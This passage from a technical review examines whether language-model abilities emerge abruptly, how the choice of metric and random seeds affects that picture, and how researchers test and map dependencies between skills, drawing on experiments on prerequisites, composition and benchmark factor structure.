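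At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that failed badly. The proportion of successes grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched from failure to success once successes outnumbered failures. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one model at each size may well see a leap from failure to success, even though the chance of success rose by only 20 percentage points. With other random seeds, the same experiment produced a smooth curve.

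This split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring rule did not cause it. The jump in a single model can therefore be real even when the average over many models rises smoothly. Averages can also be ambiguous, since a mean of 70% could come from models that all score about 70%, or from a mix in which seven in ten score 100% and the rest score zero.

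One change was abrupt. No model with fewer than three layers could handle the longer numbers, but some with three layers could. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum. A few successes among many small models might therefore be an early sign of an ability that the typical model still lacks.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset some of their final parts to random values, and retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs fell into two groups. Some scored near zero on MMLU because they did not produce answers in the required format, and the others scored at least as well as guessing. All of the larger model's runs scored at about the level of guessing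 or better. This agrees with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding about format, but it is weaker evidence about large models trained from scratch.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also describes abrupt changes that do not depend on a pass mark. Several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed together in the small models it studied.

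### Sharp, predictable and useful

In October 2026, the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The dispute has lasted partly because people use "emergent" to mean three different things, and evidence about one often doesn't settle the others.

How sharply an ability seems to appear depends on what the analyst plots on each axis. Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until loss fell to 2.2, then climbed gradually as it fell further. An ability can therefore be absent in one model and present in the next without a sudden jump in scores.

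Whether anyone could have predicted a change is a separate question from how steep it is. The fifty-token scores in the table rise steeply, but an analyst who knew the trend in token accuracy could have calculated them in advance. The MMLU scores in Du and colleagues' experiment rise gently, but nothing in the flat part of the curve indicates when the rise will start. An unexpected gentle rise may therefore be a bigger problem for forecasting than a steep rise that was expected.

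The right measure also depends on whether an ability is useful only above a certain level. A bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, but a summary with one wrong word may be almost as good as a perfect one. Exact match is therefore the right measure for the account number, even though it exaggerates the pace of learning. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they knew of no studies of whether human judgments have thresholds of this kind. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a 2025 paper, makes the related point that a metric's mathematical form matters, but so does what it means for mastery of the task.

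Usefulness probably matters most for cascades. Suppose a program can build on a model's output only when the output is entirely correct. The model's token accuracy may improve steadily, but the program will start to work only when exact matches become common. The jump in exact matches is then not evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but it can still start a real cascade outside the model, even if a smoother metric exists.

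Krakauer and colleagues object to the whole debate on different grounds. They argue that in physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised itself so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. Engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass, for example, without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense can be gradual, and an abrupt change is not enough to establish it. A program that fails until someone adds its last component will improve abruptly, but they would not call the improvement emergent.

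"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" lists five conditions for emergence, at least some of which should typically hold: new organisation that appears as the system grows, a rapid change between states, compressed internal representations, new building blocks for encoding regularities, and skills from one task that help with different ones. Test scores alone cannot establish most of these, so the paper calls for evidence from inside the network. One candidate for emergence is a model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello and formed an internal representation of the board, though a later study suggested that this representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

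Their stricter definition would leave out too much for detecting cascades, because adding a last component can unlock other tasks even if nothing in the model has reorganised. But an analyst hopes to find something close to their fifth condition, because a jump that comes with an internal structure the model uses on several tasks would be better evidence of a cascade than a jump alone.

### A procedure for choosing the metric

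The analyst should begin by scoring partial success alongside complete success. Partial success could be the number of correct tokens or steps in a long answer, or the probability of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, with the chance level marked on the graph. A cloze version of the questions helps the analyst tell whether an improvement comes from knowledge or from familiarity with the format. If only the all-or-nothing score jumps, the scoring rule is the likely cause. If the partial score jumps too, the analyst should look for a change in the model or its training.

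The test also needs enough questions to distinguish a low success rate from zero. When a model gets none of n questions right, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the analyst needs about 3,000 questions. Multiple-choice tests need more, because lucky guesses add noise. With four options, a test needs about 7,500 questions for one percentage point above chance to equal two standard errors.

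Where the budget allows, the next step is to train several models at each size with different seeds and plot every result as well as the average. If an ability appears in one run out of ten, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training that many models is feasible only at small sizes. Asking one finished model the same question repeatedly takes much less compute, but it measures variation in that model's answers, not differences between training runs.

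Plotting the scores against loss as well as compute can show whether a jump comes from better training or from size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones with the same compute, and that the gap vanished once all the models had the same extra training. However, loss depends on the text it is measured on and on how the developer divides that text into tokens. To compare two model series trained on different text, Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on the same held-out documents. Loss also doesn't reflect abilities that come from later reinforcement learning, so for models that have had a lot of it, a capability index that leaves out the test in question may be a better horizontal axis.

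Finally, the analyst should decide what level of performance counts as usable before seeing the results, and report it separately. Suppose an office will rely on the ten-token answers only if 90% are completely correct. This requires 98.95% accuracy on each token, which none of the seven models in the table reaches. The analyst would report that token accuracy has risen by three points per model with no break, that exact matches have risen from 11% to 82%, and that the best model needs about one more point of token accuracy to meet the office's standard.

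## Testing whether one skill must come before another

Most children learn to ride a bicycle before they learn algebra, but they don't need to ride a bicycle to learn algebra. Similarly, if AI models usually gain skill A before skill B, B may depend on A, or B may be harder or rarer in the training data. Improving A brings B closer only if B depends on A, so an analyst looking for cascades needs more evidence than the order in which skills appeared.

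### Skills that appear in sequence without depending on each other

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated tasks. Each task was to determine whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones held an odd or even number of ones. One task came up ten times as often as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one, as if learning the common task had unlocked the rare one. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

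They explain it as competition for the network's capacity to learn, and describe the competition with an equation:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀)

Here u_i is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, p_i is how often the skill comes up, η sets the overall speed, and N₀ stands for wasted effort. With frequencies of 1 and 0.1 and no wasted effort, the common skill initially gets 91% of the learning and the rare one gets 9%. As the common skill nears completion, its share shrinks and the network learns the rare skill faster. Learning both takes about twice as long as learning one, despite the tenfold difference in frequency, and the same was true of the real network.

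In another experiment, a network learned a common task and a rare task one after the other, but this sequence disappeared when each task had its own part of the network. If the rare task had needed the common one, separating them should have slowed learning of the rare task.

The equation can also include real dependencies, and it then produces plausible learning curves for any map of skills. Liu and colleagues describe the reverse problem, inferring the map from learning curves, as extremely challenging.

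### Training with and without the prerequisite

A better test is to vary the training data. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, train one copy of a model on the later skill alone and another on an even mixture of the later skill and its supposed prerequisite. Both copies get the same number of training steps. If the second copy ends with a lower loss on the later skill, or reaches a chosen loss in fewer steps, training on the supposed prerequisite helps.

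The equal budget makes this test hard to pass. The second copy gets only half as much practice at the later skill, so it does better only if practice at the earlier skill improves the later one more than the practice it replaced. A prerequisite that helps only a little may fail the test. An easier version adds practice at the earlier skill without cutting practice at the later one, but then any benefit could come from the extra training.

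One experiment used chains of simple statements, such as "r is 1, y is the opposite of r, b is the opposite of y". To work out the third variable, b, the model has to work out y first. A model with 125 million parameters reached the target loss on the third variable in 35.9% fewer steps when it trained equally on the first three variables than when it trained only on the third. Only a third of the examples in the equal mix were about the third variable, so the model needed roughly a fifth as many of them.

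The effect also appeared with ordinary text. A model learned to write questions in Spanish better when three quarters of its training went to writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages. Its loss was 4.1% lower than when it trained only on writing questions in Spanish. This modest gain shows that the other skills help, but not that they are necessary.

A skill can help a model learn another skill without being a logical prerequisite for it. In three-digit addition, the model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, although working out the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit. An analyst who treated every helpful skill as a prerequisite would get this dependency backwards and conclude that the tens digit must come first.

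The analyst can check that the help is specific by replacing one of the skills with an unrelated one of similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues did this with three tasks. The first was to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the second the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the third the parity of all four. The network began to learn the third task just after it had mastered the other two. This could have been because four-bit parity is harder, so they replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the first two. The network learned this task much later. Learning the first two tasks had therefore helped the network learn the original third task sooner.

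Testing every pair of skills takes 55 training runs for ten skills and 5,050 for 100, before any repeats with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues also offer an approximation that uses less compute, which is to train briefly on one skill at a time and record which other skills improve.

The result depends on how the experimenter divides the skills. When Chen and colleagues grouped one set of instructions by type, 97.4% of the possible arrows appeared, meaning that almost every group helped every other. When they grouped legal texts by source, only 3.9% appeared. Neither grouping gave a useful order, and a random division of the data would also make every group seem to help every other.

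### How simple parts make a complex skill learnable

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) explains mathematically why a missing step can matter so much. Suppose a network receives 100 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the right answer depends on only three of them, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The network has to discover which three.

If the answer is z₁z₂z₃, knowing one or even two of the inputs doesn't help you predict it. For example, whether z₁ is +1 or −1, the answer is +1 half the time and −1 half the time.

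Now suppose the answer is z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. The average answer is +1 when z₁ is +1 and −1 when z₁ is −1, so the network can find z₁ first. When z₁ is +1, the average answer is 2 if z₂ is +1 and 0 if z₂ is −1, so the network can find z₂ next. When both are +1, the answer is 3 or 1 depending on z₃. Each simpler term helps the network find the next variable.

Abbe and colleagues proved that, for a certain kind of two-layer network, the number of examples needed to learn the staircase grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. That many examples are not enough to learn z₁z₂z₃ on its own. Their later paper, *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), conjectures that training time grows with the square of the number of inputs for the staircase and with the cube for the lone product, and proves a version of this for some functions. With 100 inputs, that is 10,000 versus a million, ignoring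 constant factors. Learning without the steps takes much more training but is still possible.

The with-and-without test can also miss prerequisites that can substitute for each other. In z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, removing either of the two middle terms still leaves a staircase. Removing both breaks it, because the last term then introduces two new variables at once. An analyst who removed one supposed prerequisite at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though the network needs at least one of them.

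In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on large red circles and on images that changed one property at a time, such as large red triangles, then tested it on combinations it had never seen. The generator began to produce images with two changed properties correctly at about the 20th pass through the training data, and small blue triangles, which change all three, at about the 40th. It learned to control colour last, which delayed the whole combination. Accuracy on small blue triangles therefore rose suddenly, for the same reason as in the product formula for tasks that need several skills.

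Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training examples of one class from 0 to 300, which is more informative than only including or removing the class. About ten examples were enough for the model to start changing colours, but it learned to change shapes only above a higher threshold.

They describe the general pattern with a simple formula. If a model has probability p of learning each part at each time step, and learns the parts independently, the chance that it has all n parts after t steps is:

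P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p at 10%, the chance that a model has all the parts passes 50% after 7 steps for one part, 26 steps for ten parts and 48 steps for a hundred. The number of steps grows much more slowly than the number of parts, so a model that keeps learning parts could gain many combinations in a short time. But the formula applies only if a model with all the parts can combine them without further learning.

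### Knowledge that joins up

A small amount of extra data can also unlock many combinations by connecting facts the model already has. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on an artificial language with rules about which words belong together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and soon afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences from given words. It took longer still to learn which descriptions fit which things.

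To test which skills depended on others, Lubana and colleagues increased the number of descriptive properties in the language. The model then took longer to learn which descriptions were valid and to learn to unscramble sentences containing them. Its grammar and ability to unscramble other sentences were essentially unaffected. Delaying one skill to see which others are delayed is a useful alternative to removing it. In this experiment, though, the larger vocabulary may also have made unscrambling harder directly.

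Their explanation comes from percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into one large network. Imagine drawing a line between a thing and a property whenever a training sentence mentions them together. If men and lawyers are both linked to walking, and men are also linked to jumping, the model can infer that lawyers can jump. With few lines, there are only small, separate clusters. A large cluster forms when the fraction of possible lines that exist passes a threshold:

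p_c ≈ 1 / √(E × K)

Here E is the number of things and K is the number of properties. A typical class in the experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold for that class is about 400 lines, or 0.25% of the pairs. Just above the threshold, a few more examples let the model infer many combinations it has never seen.

The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the training needed to reach the transition, and the experiment matched this for judging which descriptions were valid. But with four times as many properties, unscrambling began about eight times later, which Lubana and colleagues could not explain. They could predict when the underlying knowledge would become connected, but not when a skill that used it would appear.

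### Whether models can combine the skills they have

A model that has mastered two skills separately can still fail at tasks that need both. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this in mathematics by using reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of skills, without any problem that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when a solution required them together.

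Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) reported more encouraging results in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models could then handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions in unfamiliar shapes. They mastered evenly balanced expressions sooner than long, lopsided ones, so the order of learning depended on how the parts fit together as well as on the parts themselves.

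Yuan and colleagues also reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this, using chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the models had already seen some two-part chains, but brought no improvement if they had seen only the separate parts.

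Practice at short combinations seems to carry over to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without two-part problems, then tested the models on three-part problems. The two-part practice raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, whereas training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

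In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model could use its skill at short tasks to teach itself longer ones. The model solved the parts of a long problem, a fixed rule usually joined the answers, and the model then trained on the result as if it were correct. Each round used longer problems. For comparison, other copies of the model trained on their own direct answers to the same long problems.

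| Task | Starting skill | Tested on | Accuracy after training on direct answers | Accuracy after training on joined answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route through rooms | 1 room | 2–13 rooms | 0% | 81% |
| Adding two numbers | 3–7 digits | 8–23 digits | 0% | 94% |
| Finding the longest run of a repeated symbol | 6–10 symbols | 11–83 symbols | 76% | 98% |
| Writing chains of text-processing commands | 1 command | 2–6 commands | At most 11% | 83–94% |

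In the last task, the model trained on chains of up to four commands but also improved on longer ones. Between the first and third rounds, its accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on six-command chains, 10 on five-command chains and no more than about 4 on shorter ones.

These gains depended heavily on how well the model had learned the parts. Models that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached 81% on the longer routes, while models that started with 79.9% reached only 19%. A moderate improvement in the starting skill therefore made a very large difference on the longer routes. An analyst would look for this pattern at the start of a cascade.

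Correct partial answers can still produce a wrong final answer if the rule for combining them is wrong. For example, adding numbers in separate blocks of digits gives a wrong total when one block carries a digit into the next. When Shin and colleagues left examples with this error in the training data, accuracy on 8- to 23-digit sums was 34%, compared with 94% without them.

The joined answers can also leave gaps in the model's examples. A program that picks the longer of two runs never produces a run longer than either, so the model had no correct examples of long runs that crossed the join. Its accuracy on these runs fell to nearly zero once the combined run was three symbols longer than either part, even though its overall score was 98%. In the command task, the model's accuracy was 88% when it had practised combining every command in the chain, but 46% when it had practised each command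 only on its own.

Shin and colleagues also offer a likely explanation for the conflicting results on reinforcement learning, which is that the method can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. Their model had practised chains of one and two string operations, but it never solved a longer chain and learned nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of five. After a short period of training on joined answers, only 77% of which were correct, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on chains of five to 19%. On three-function Python programs, which the model could sometimes solve already, the extra training halved the resources needed to reach about 55%. The preparation was therefore necessary for the string task, at least within the budget, but not for the Python task.

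### Prerequisites that models did without

Models don't always solve a problem through the steps a person would expect. Shin and colleagues gave models questions such as "When did the state where Michael Schwerner died become a right to work state?", which seem to require finding the state first. On questions with four steps, their largest model gave the right final answer 70.5% of the time. In about half of those cases, its answer to at least one of the four steps, including the last, differed from the reference answer. Some of these differences were only in wording. But at the last step the model also saw the original question and the source passages, so it may sometimes have found the answer without the earlier steps.

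In the addition experiment, the model did not need to practice sums with a carry between blocks. It could still solve them after Shin and colleagues removed every newly built example. It had seen carries inside blocks, and probably applied what it had learned there to new positions.

Models can also learn skills out of the expected order when the data is more realistic. When Okawa and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces, the model got one unseen combination right earlier than the combinations it had trained on. They attribute this to the imbalance between women and men in the photographs. A common feature changed the expected order, much as in the domino effect.

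### From small models to large ones

Most of these systems are tiny compared with leading models, and the experimenters chose the skills, the parts and the rules for joining them. Okawa and colleagues compare their approach to research on mice and fruit flies, and warn against applying the results directly to large models. The numerical thresholds are the least likely to hold in those models, since they depend on features such as the number of properties in an invented language.

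Some dependencies in ordinary language models have better evidence. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict what came next. Induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern, appeared at the same time. An induction head uses the output of a simpler component that forms first, in an earlier layer. A one-layer model has no later layer where an induction head could form. Because this mechanism explains the order, the evidence for a dependency is much stronger than order alone would provide.

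Results from small models can also be useful at somewhat larger sizes. Chen and colleagues used a map of skills learned on a 125-million-parameter model to choose training data for one ten times as large. With a 3-billion-parameter model, their method gave better results after 1 billion additional tokens than an even mixture of data did after 3 billion. These results support the method as a whole but don't confirm any particular arrow in the map.

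For the largest models, the main obstacle is producing a comparison copy that lacks the first skill. Their training text contains at least traces of almost every common skill, so it is hard to train a copy without any exposure to arithmetic or English grammar. Developers can still run the test during later training, where they control the examples more closely. Outsiders can do the same with open models, and should repeat the test at two or more model sizes to see whether the benefit of having the first skill shrinks as models grow.

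Researchers can also disable a component inside a trained model and see which skills fail. Kendiukhov describes this as a test of whether the component is necessary for a behaviour. The training test instead checks whether a model needs one skill to learn another. The two results can differ because a model may stop using the first skill once it has learned the second. Disabling the first skill would then leave the second intact, even though the model could not have learned the second without it.

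## Drawing a map of which capabilities depend on which

The training experiments in the previous section test one dependency at a time. Looking for a cascade requires a map of many dependencies, where each node is a capability and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A helps with B. Training models to test every arrow would take too long, so most maps rely on expert opinion, patterns in benchmark scores or suggestions from a language model.

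### Asking experts

Cremer and Whittlestone propose a method with three steps. First, the analyst chooses an event to watch for and asks experts for milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts only about what they know from their own work. A machine learning researcher has no special knowledge of what human-level AI would require, but does know where current methods fail, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines seem to lack. Overcoming each of these limitations then becomes a milestone. Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones, either separately at first or as a group, and vote if they can't agree. Finally, the experts identify the "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck that must be passed to reach an important later milestone.

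Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with an imagined study of AI-assisted election manipulation. The analyst would interview people who run online political campaigns and might learn that voters stop talking to accounts once they realise they are automated. Specialists in language software, child language development and evolution would then map the skills a more convincing account needs. If many of those skills depended on recognising a writer's mood, that ability would be a canary.

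Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, who described what they thought was holding machine learning back. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows without the experts, and they call the map "far from definitive". The trial shows what a map could look like, but it did not test whether a group of experts can draw a good one.

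They identified three possible canaries:

- **Disentangled representations.** The system represents the separate parts of its input separately and can assign values to variables. Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory would depend on this.
- **Flexible memory.** The system can store, recognise and reuse what it has learned. This would allow it to keep learning and to revise old interpretations when new information arrives.
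- **Positing unobservables.** The system can use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

No one seems to have published a systematic check of how these canaries have fared, and doing so would be hard because none came with a test or a pass mark. The best recent evidence on the first canary is indirect. *H-Probes* (2026) reports that simple decoders could recover tree-like structure from the internal activity of language models, in small artificial puzzles and in school mathematics problems. This suggests the models organise some of what they read, but the puzzles involved only short paths through small trees, and there is limited evidence that the models use the structure.

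Language models now write grammatically and do a lot of mathematics, both of which the map placed after the first canary, disentangled representations. Either the models acquired these representations without anyone recording when, or they didn't need them, and in both cases the canary gave no usable warning.

Flexible memory looks less advanced. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) still described language models' skills and knowledge as static after training. An AI agent can save notes and reread them later, but it's unclear from the definition whether that counts as flexible memory. The third canary is even harder to judge, because a language model has been trained on text about numbers and intentions and may not need to infer them from a scene.

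### Counting the tasks that a skill unlocks

Another problem with choosing canaries by counting arrows is that arrows don't show how prerequisites combine. If arrows run from A and B to C, C may need both, or either may be enough. The map has to record which, because a new skill has very different effects in the two cases.

Suppose there are four skills, a, b, c and d, and six tasks, which require {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,b,c}, {b,c}, {a,d} and {b,c,d}. Each task requires every skill in its brackets. If we draw an arrow from each skill to each task that requires it, a, b and c each have four outgoing arrows and d has two. The table shows how many tasks become possible when a system gains a or d.

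| Skills already held | Tasks unlocked by adding a | Tasks unlocked by adding d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| b and c | 3 | 1 |
| b, c and d | 4 | – |
| a, b and c | – | 2 |

Adding skill a to a system with no skills unlocks no tasks, even though four tasks need it. Once the system has b and c, adding a unlocks three tasks and adding d unlocks one. If the system then gains a, adding d unlocks two tasks instead of one, because the system now lacks only d for the task that needs {a,d}. The number of tasks a skill unlocks therefore depends on what the system can already do, so an analyst has to recalculate it after every gain.

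Now suppose that either a or d is enough for the task that needed both. The arrows on the map stay the same, but the number of tasks each skill unlocks changes. If the system already has b and c, adding a unlocks four tasks and adding d unlocks two, but adding d after a unlocks only one. Having one skill makes another more valuable when a task needs both, and less valuable when either is enough.

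These gains turn into a cascade if one of the newly possible tasks supplies another skill. In the original set of six tasks, suppose the one needing {a,b,c} is writing practice material that teaches the system d. A system with b and c that gains a can then do three more tasks. Doing one of them teaches it d, which lets it do the remaining two, so gaining a unlocks five tasks instead of three.

Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, studied the same count in cooking, software and the spelling of words. They call the things people make products and the parts of those things components. A component's usefulness is the number of products one can make that contain it. Their cooking data had 56,498 recipes and 381 ingredients. With 127 of the ingredients, a cook could make 89 recipes with cocoa and 43 with cayenne. With all 381, the cook could make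 more recipes with cayenne (7,950) than with cocoa (4,801).

Cayenne overtakes because its recipes are more complex. They have 10.6 ingredients on average, against 7.2 for cocoa, so a small kitchen is more likely to lack something they need. Fink and colleagues proved that, averaged over every possible choice of the other ingredients, the number of recipes with s ingredients that contain a given one grows approximately as follows:

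u(n′, s) ≈ u(n, s) × (n′/n)^(s−1)

Here n is the number of ingredients in the kitchen now and n′ is the number later. If the number of ingredients triples, the number of two-ingredient recipes with cocoa also triples, but the number of five-ingredient recipes with cocoa grows 81-fold.

A cook can use this formula to forecast which ingredients will matter later from only the recipes already possible. From the small kitchen, it forecasts 3,569 recipes for cayenne and 1,485 for cocoa. Both figures are much too low, but they correctly put cayenne ahead. However, 2,187 of the cayenne recipes come from a single eight-ingredient recipe in the small kitchen. Without it, the forecast for cayenne would be 1,382, and cocoa would be ahead. Such forecasts can depend heavily on one or two of the most complex products possible today.

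These changes of rank were rare for letters in words, more common for ingredients and very common for software tools. In the software data, choosing the tools that were most useful at the time produced about ten times as many products at first, but choosing tools for their later usefulness eventually produced more. AI capabilities probably resemble software tools more than letters. If so, an analyst who ranks skills by what they unlock today will tend to overlook those that complex tasks need.

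The comparison with AI has limits. Fink and colleagues assume a fixed book of recipes and average over random collections of ingredients, but AI developers choose which skills to work on. Products in their model also never become components of other products, so the model can describe sudden growth in what is possible but not the feedback in the practice-material example.

### Why all the scores rise together

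Benchmark scores are available for thousands of models, but it is hard to infer the map's arrows from them, mainly because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. This tendency is also what makes a capability index possible. Psychologists see the same pattern in human test results and summarise it with a general factor, a single score that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible.

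The general factor tends to be stronger in language models than in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that it accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The figure depends a lot on which models and tests are included, and some analyses need more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

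A general factor such as model size can make unrelated skills look connected. Suppose that size accounts for 90% of the variation in each of two skills, and that the remaining variation in one is unrelated to the remaining variation in the other. The skills will have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, but no correlation among models of the same size. Training a model on one skill would not improve the other. A map with an arrow for every strong correlation would connect almost every pair of skills.

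One remedy is to separate a language model's size from its capabilities. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores often reflect size instead of capabilities. Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that estimates capabilities from scores without separating out size.

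Another remedy is to remove the effect of time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the general factor fell from 90% to 77%. Release dates therefore account for some of the pattern, but not most of it.

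Krakauer also removed the general factor itself, and seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the general factor, so without it each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a score above average has to be offset by others below it. With five tests of equal spread, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the tests measure, so the negative average is not evidence that models trade one skill for another. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still had a positive correlation of +0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science had a correlation of −0.80.

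Correcting for the general factor can also remove a real dependency. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The map would have arrows running from one node to all the others in the deep world, and hardly any arrows in the contingent one. Cascades would be much more likely in the deep world, but benchmark scores look about the same in both.

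Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern in its data separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models did well at agentic tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. A better test would be to see whether an unusual skill that no developer has trained for rises with the general factor. Epoch AI points out that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

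### Inferring the arrows from scores

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) tries to get round the problem by comparing models with the same origin. Developers often fine-tune a published "base" model, meaning they train it further for their own purposes. Models fine-tuned from the same base share its pre-training, so differences in pre-training can't explain why their scores rise and fall together. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks.

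Their method assumes that three hidden capabilities determine the six scores, in the same way for every base model. It also assumes that each capability is a weighted sum of those before it plus an influence of its own. For the third capability, this is:

z₃ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + e₃

The order of the capabilities must be the same for every base model, though the weights w₁ and w₂ can differ. The influences, such as e₃, should be independent of one another. Data from one base model would fit many maps, so the method looks for one order that fits several base models. It first separates the independent influences within each group of models, then tries the possible orders and keeps the one that leaves the influences least entangled. An inexactness score measures the remaining entanglement, with zero for a perfect fit.

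Jin and colleagues' best result had an inexactness of 0.04 and covered four base models from the Llama and Qwen families. They left out a fifth because the fit was better without it. In the resulting map, general problem-solving contributes to instruction following, and both contribute to advanced mathematics. The researchers suggest that instruction following helps with mathematics because a model has to interpret the problem correctly and give its answer in the required format.

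They then tested one arrow by fine-tuning models on the instruction-following benchmark itself.

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Advanced mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Mathematics scores rose in the two Qwen models but not in Llama-3-8B, even though Llama's instruction-following score rose by 38 percentage points. Gemma, which wasn't one of the four base models behind the map, didn't improve in mathematics either. The arrow therefore seems to hold only for some models. Even the Qwen gains may partly reflect better formatting, and Jin and colleagues warn that a higher mathematics score may not mean better mathematical reasoning.

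The rest of the map is less stable. When Jin and colleagues added two more base models, the first capability changed from general problem-solving to a trade-off between general and specialised skills, though the arrow from instruction following to mathematics remained. When they applied the method to mathematics exams at different levels, it placed college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics. The inexactness was only 0.02, lower than the main map's, so a low score doesn't guarantee a sensible order.

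The method also assumes a causal link between every pair of capabilities. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this could mislead if two capabilities merely rise together and both contribute to a third. It seems best to treat the arrows on their map as hypotheses to test, particularly since a single fine-tuning experiment revealed an important difference between Llama and Qwen models.

### Letting a language model draw the arrows

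A language model can propose dependencies among far more skills than a group of experts could discuss. Kalyan and colleagues took more than 1,300 skills from an American framework for children under five and the Cambridge curriculum for older children. A typical skill is using words or gestures to acknowledge what someone else has said. These skills form about 900,000 possible pairs. The researchers asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to identify which skills were prerequisites for others and to rate the strength of each dependency from 1 to 5.

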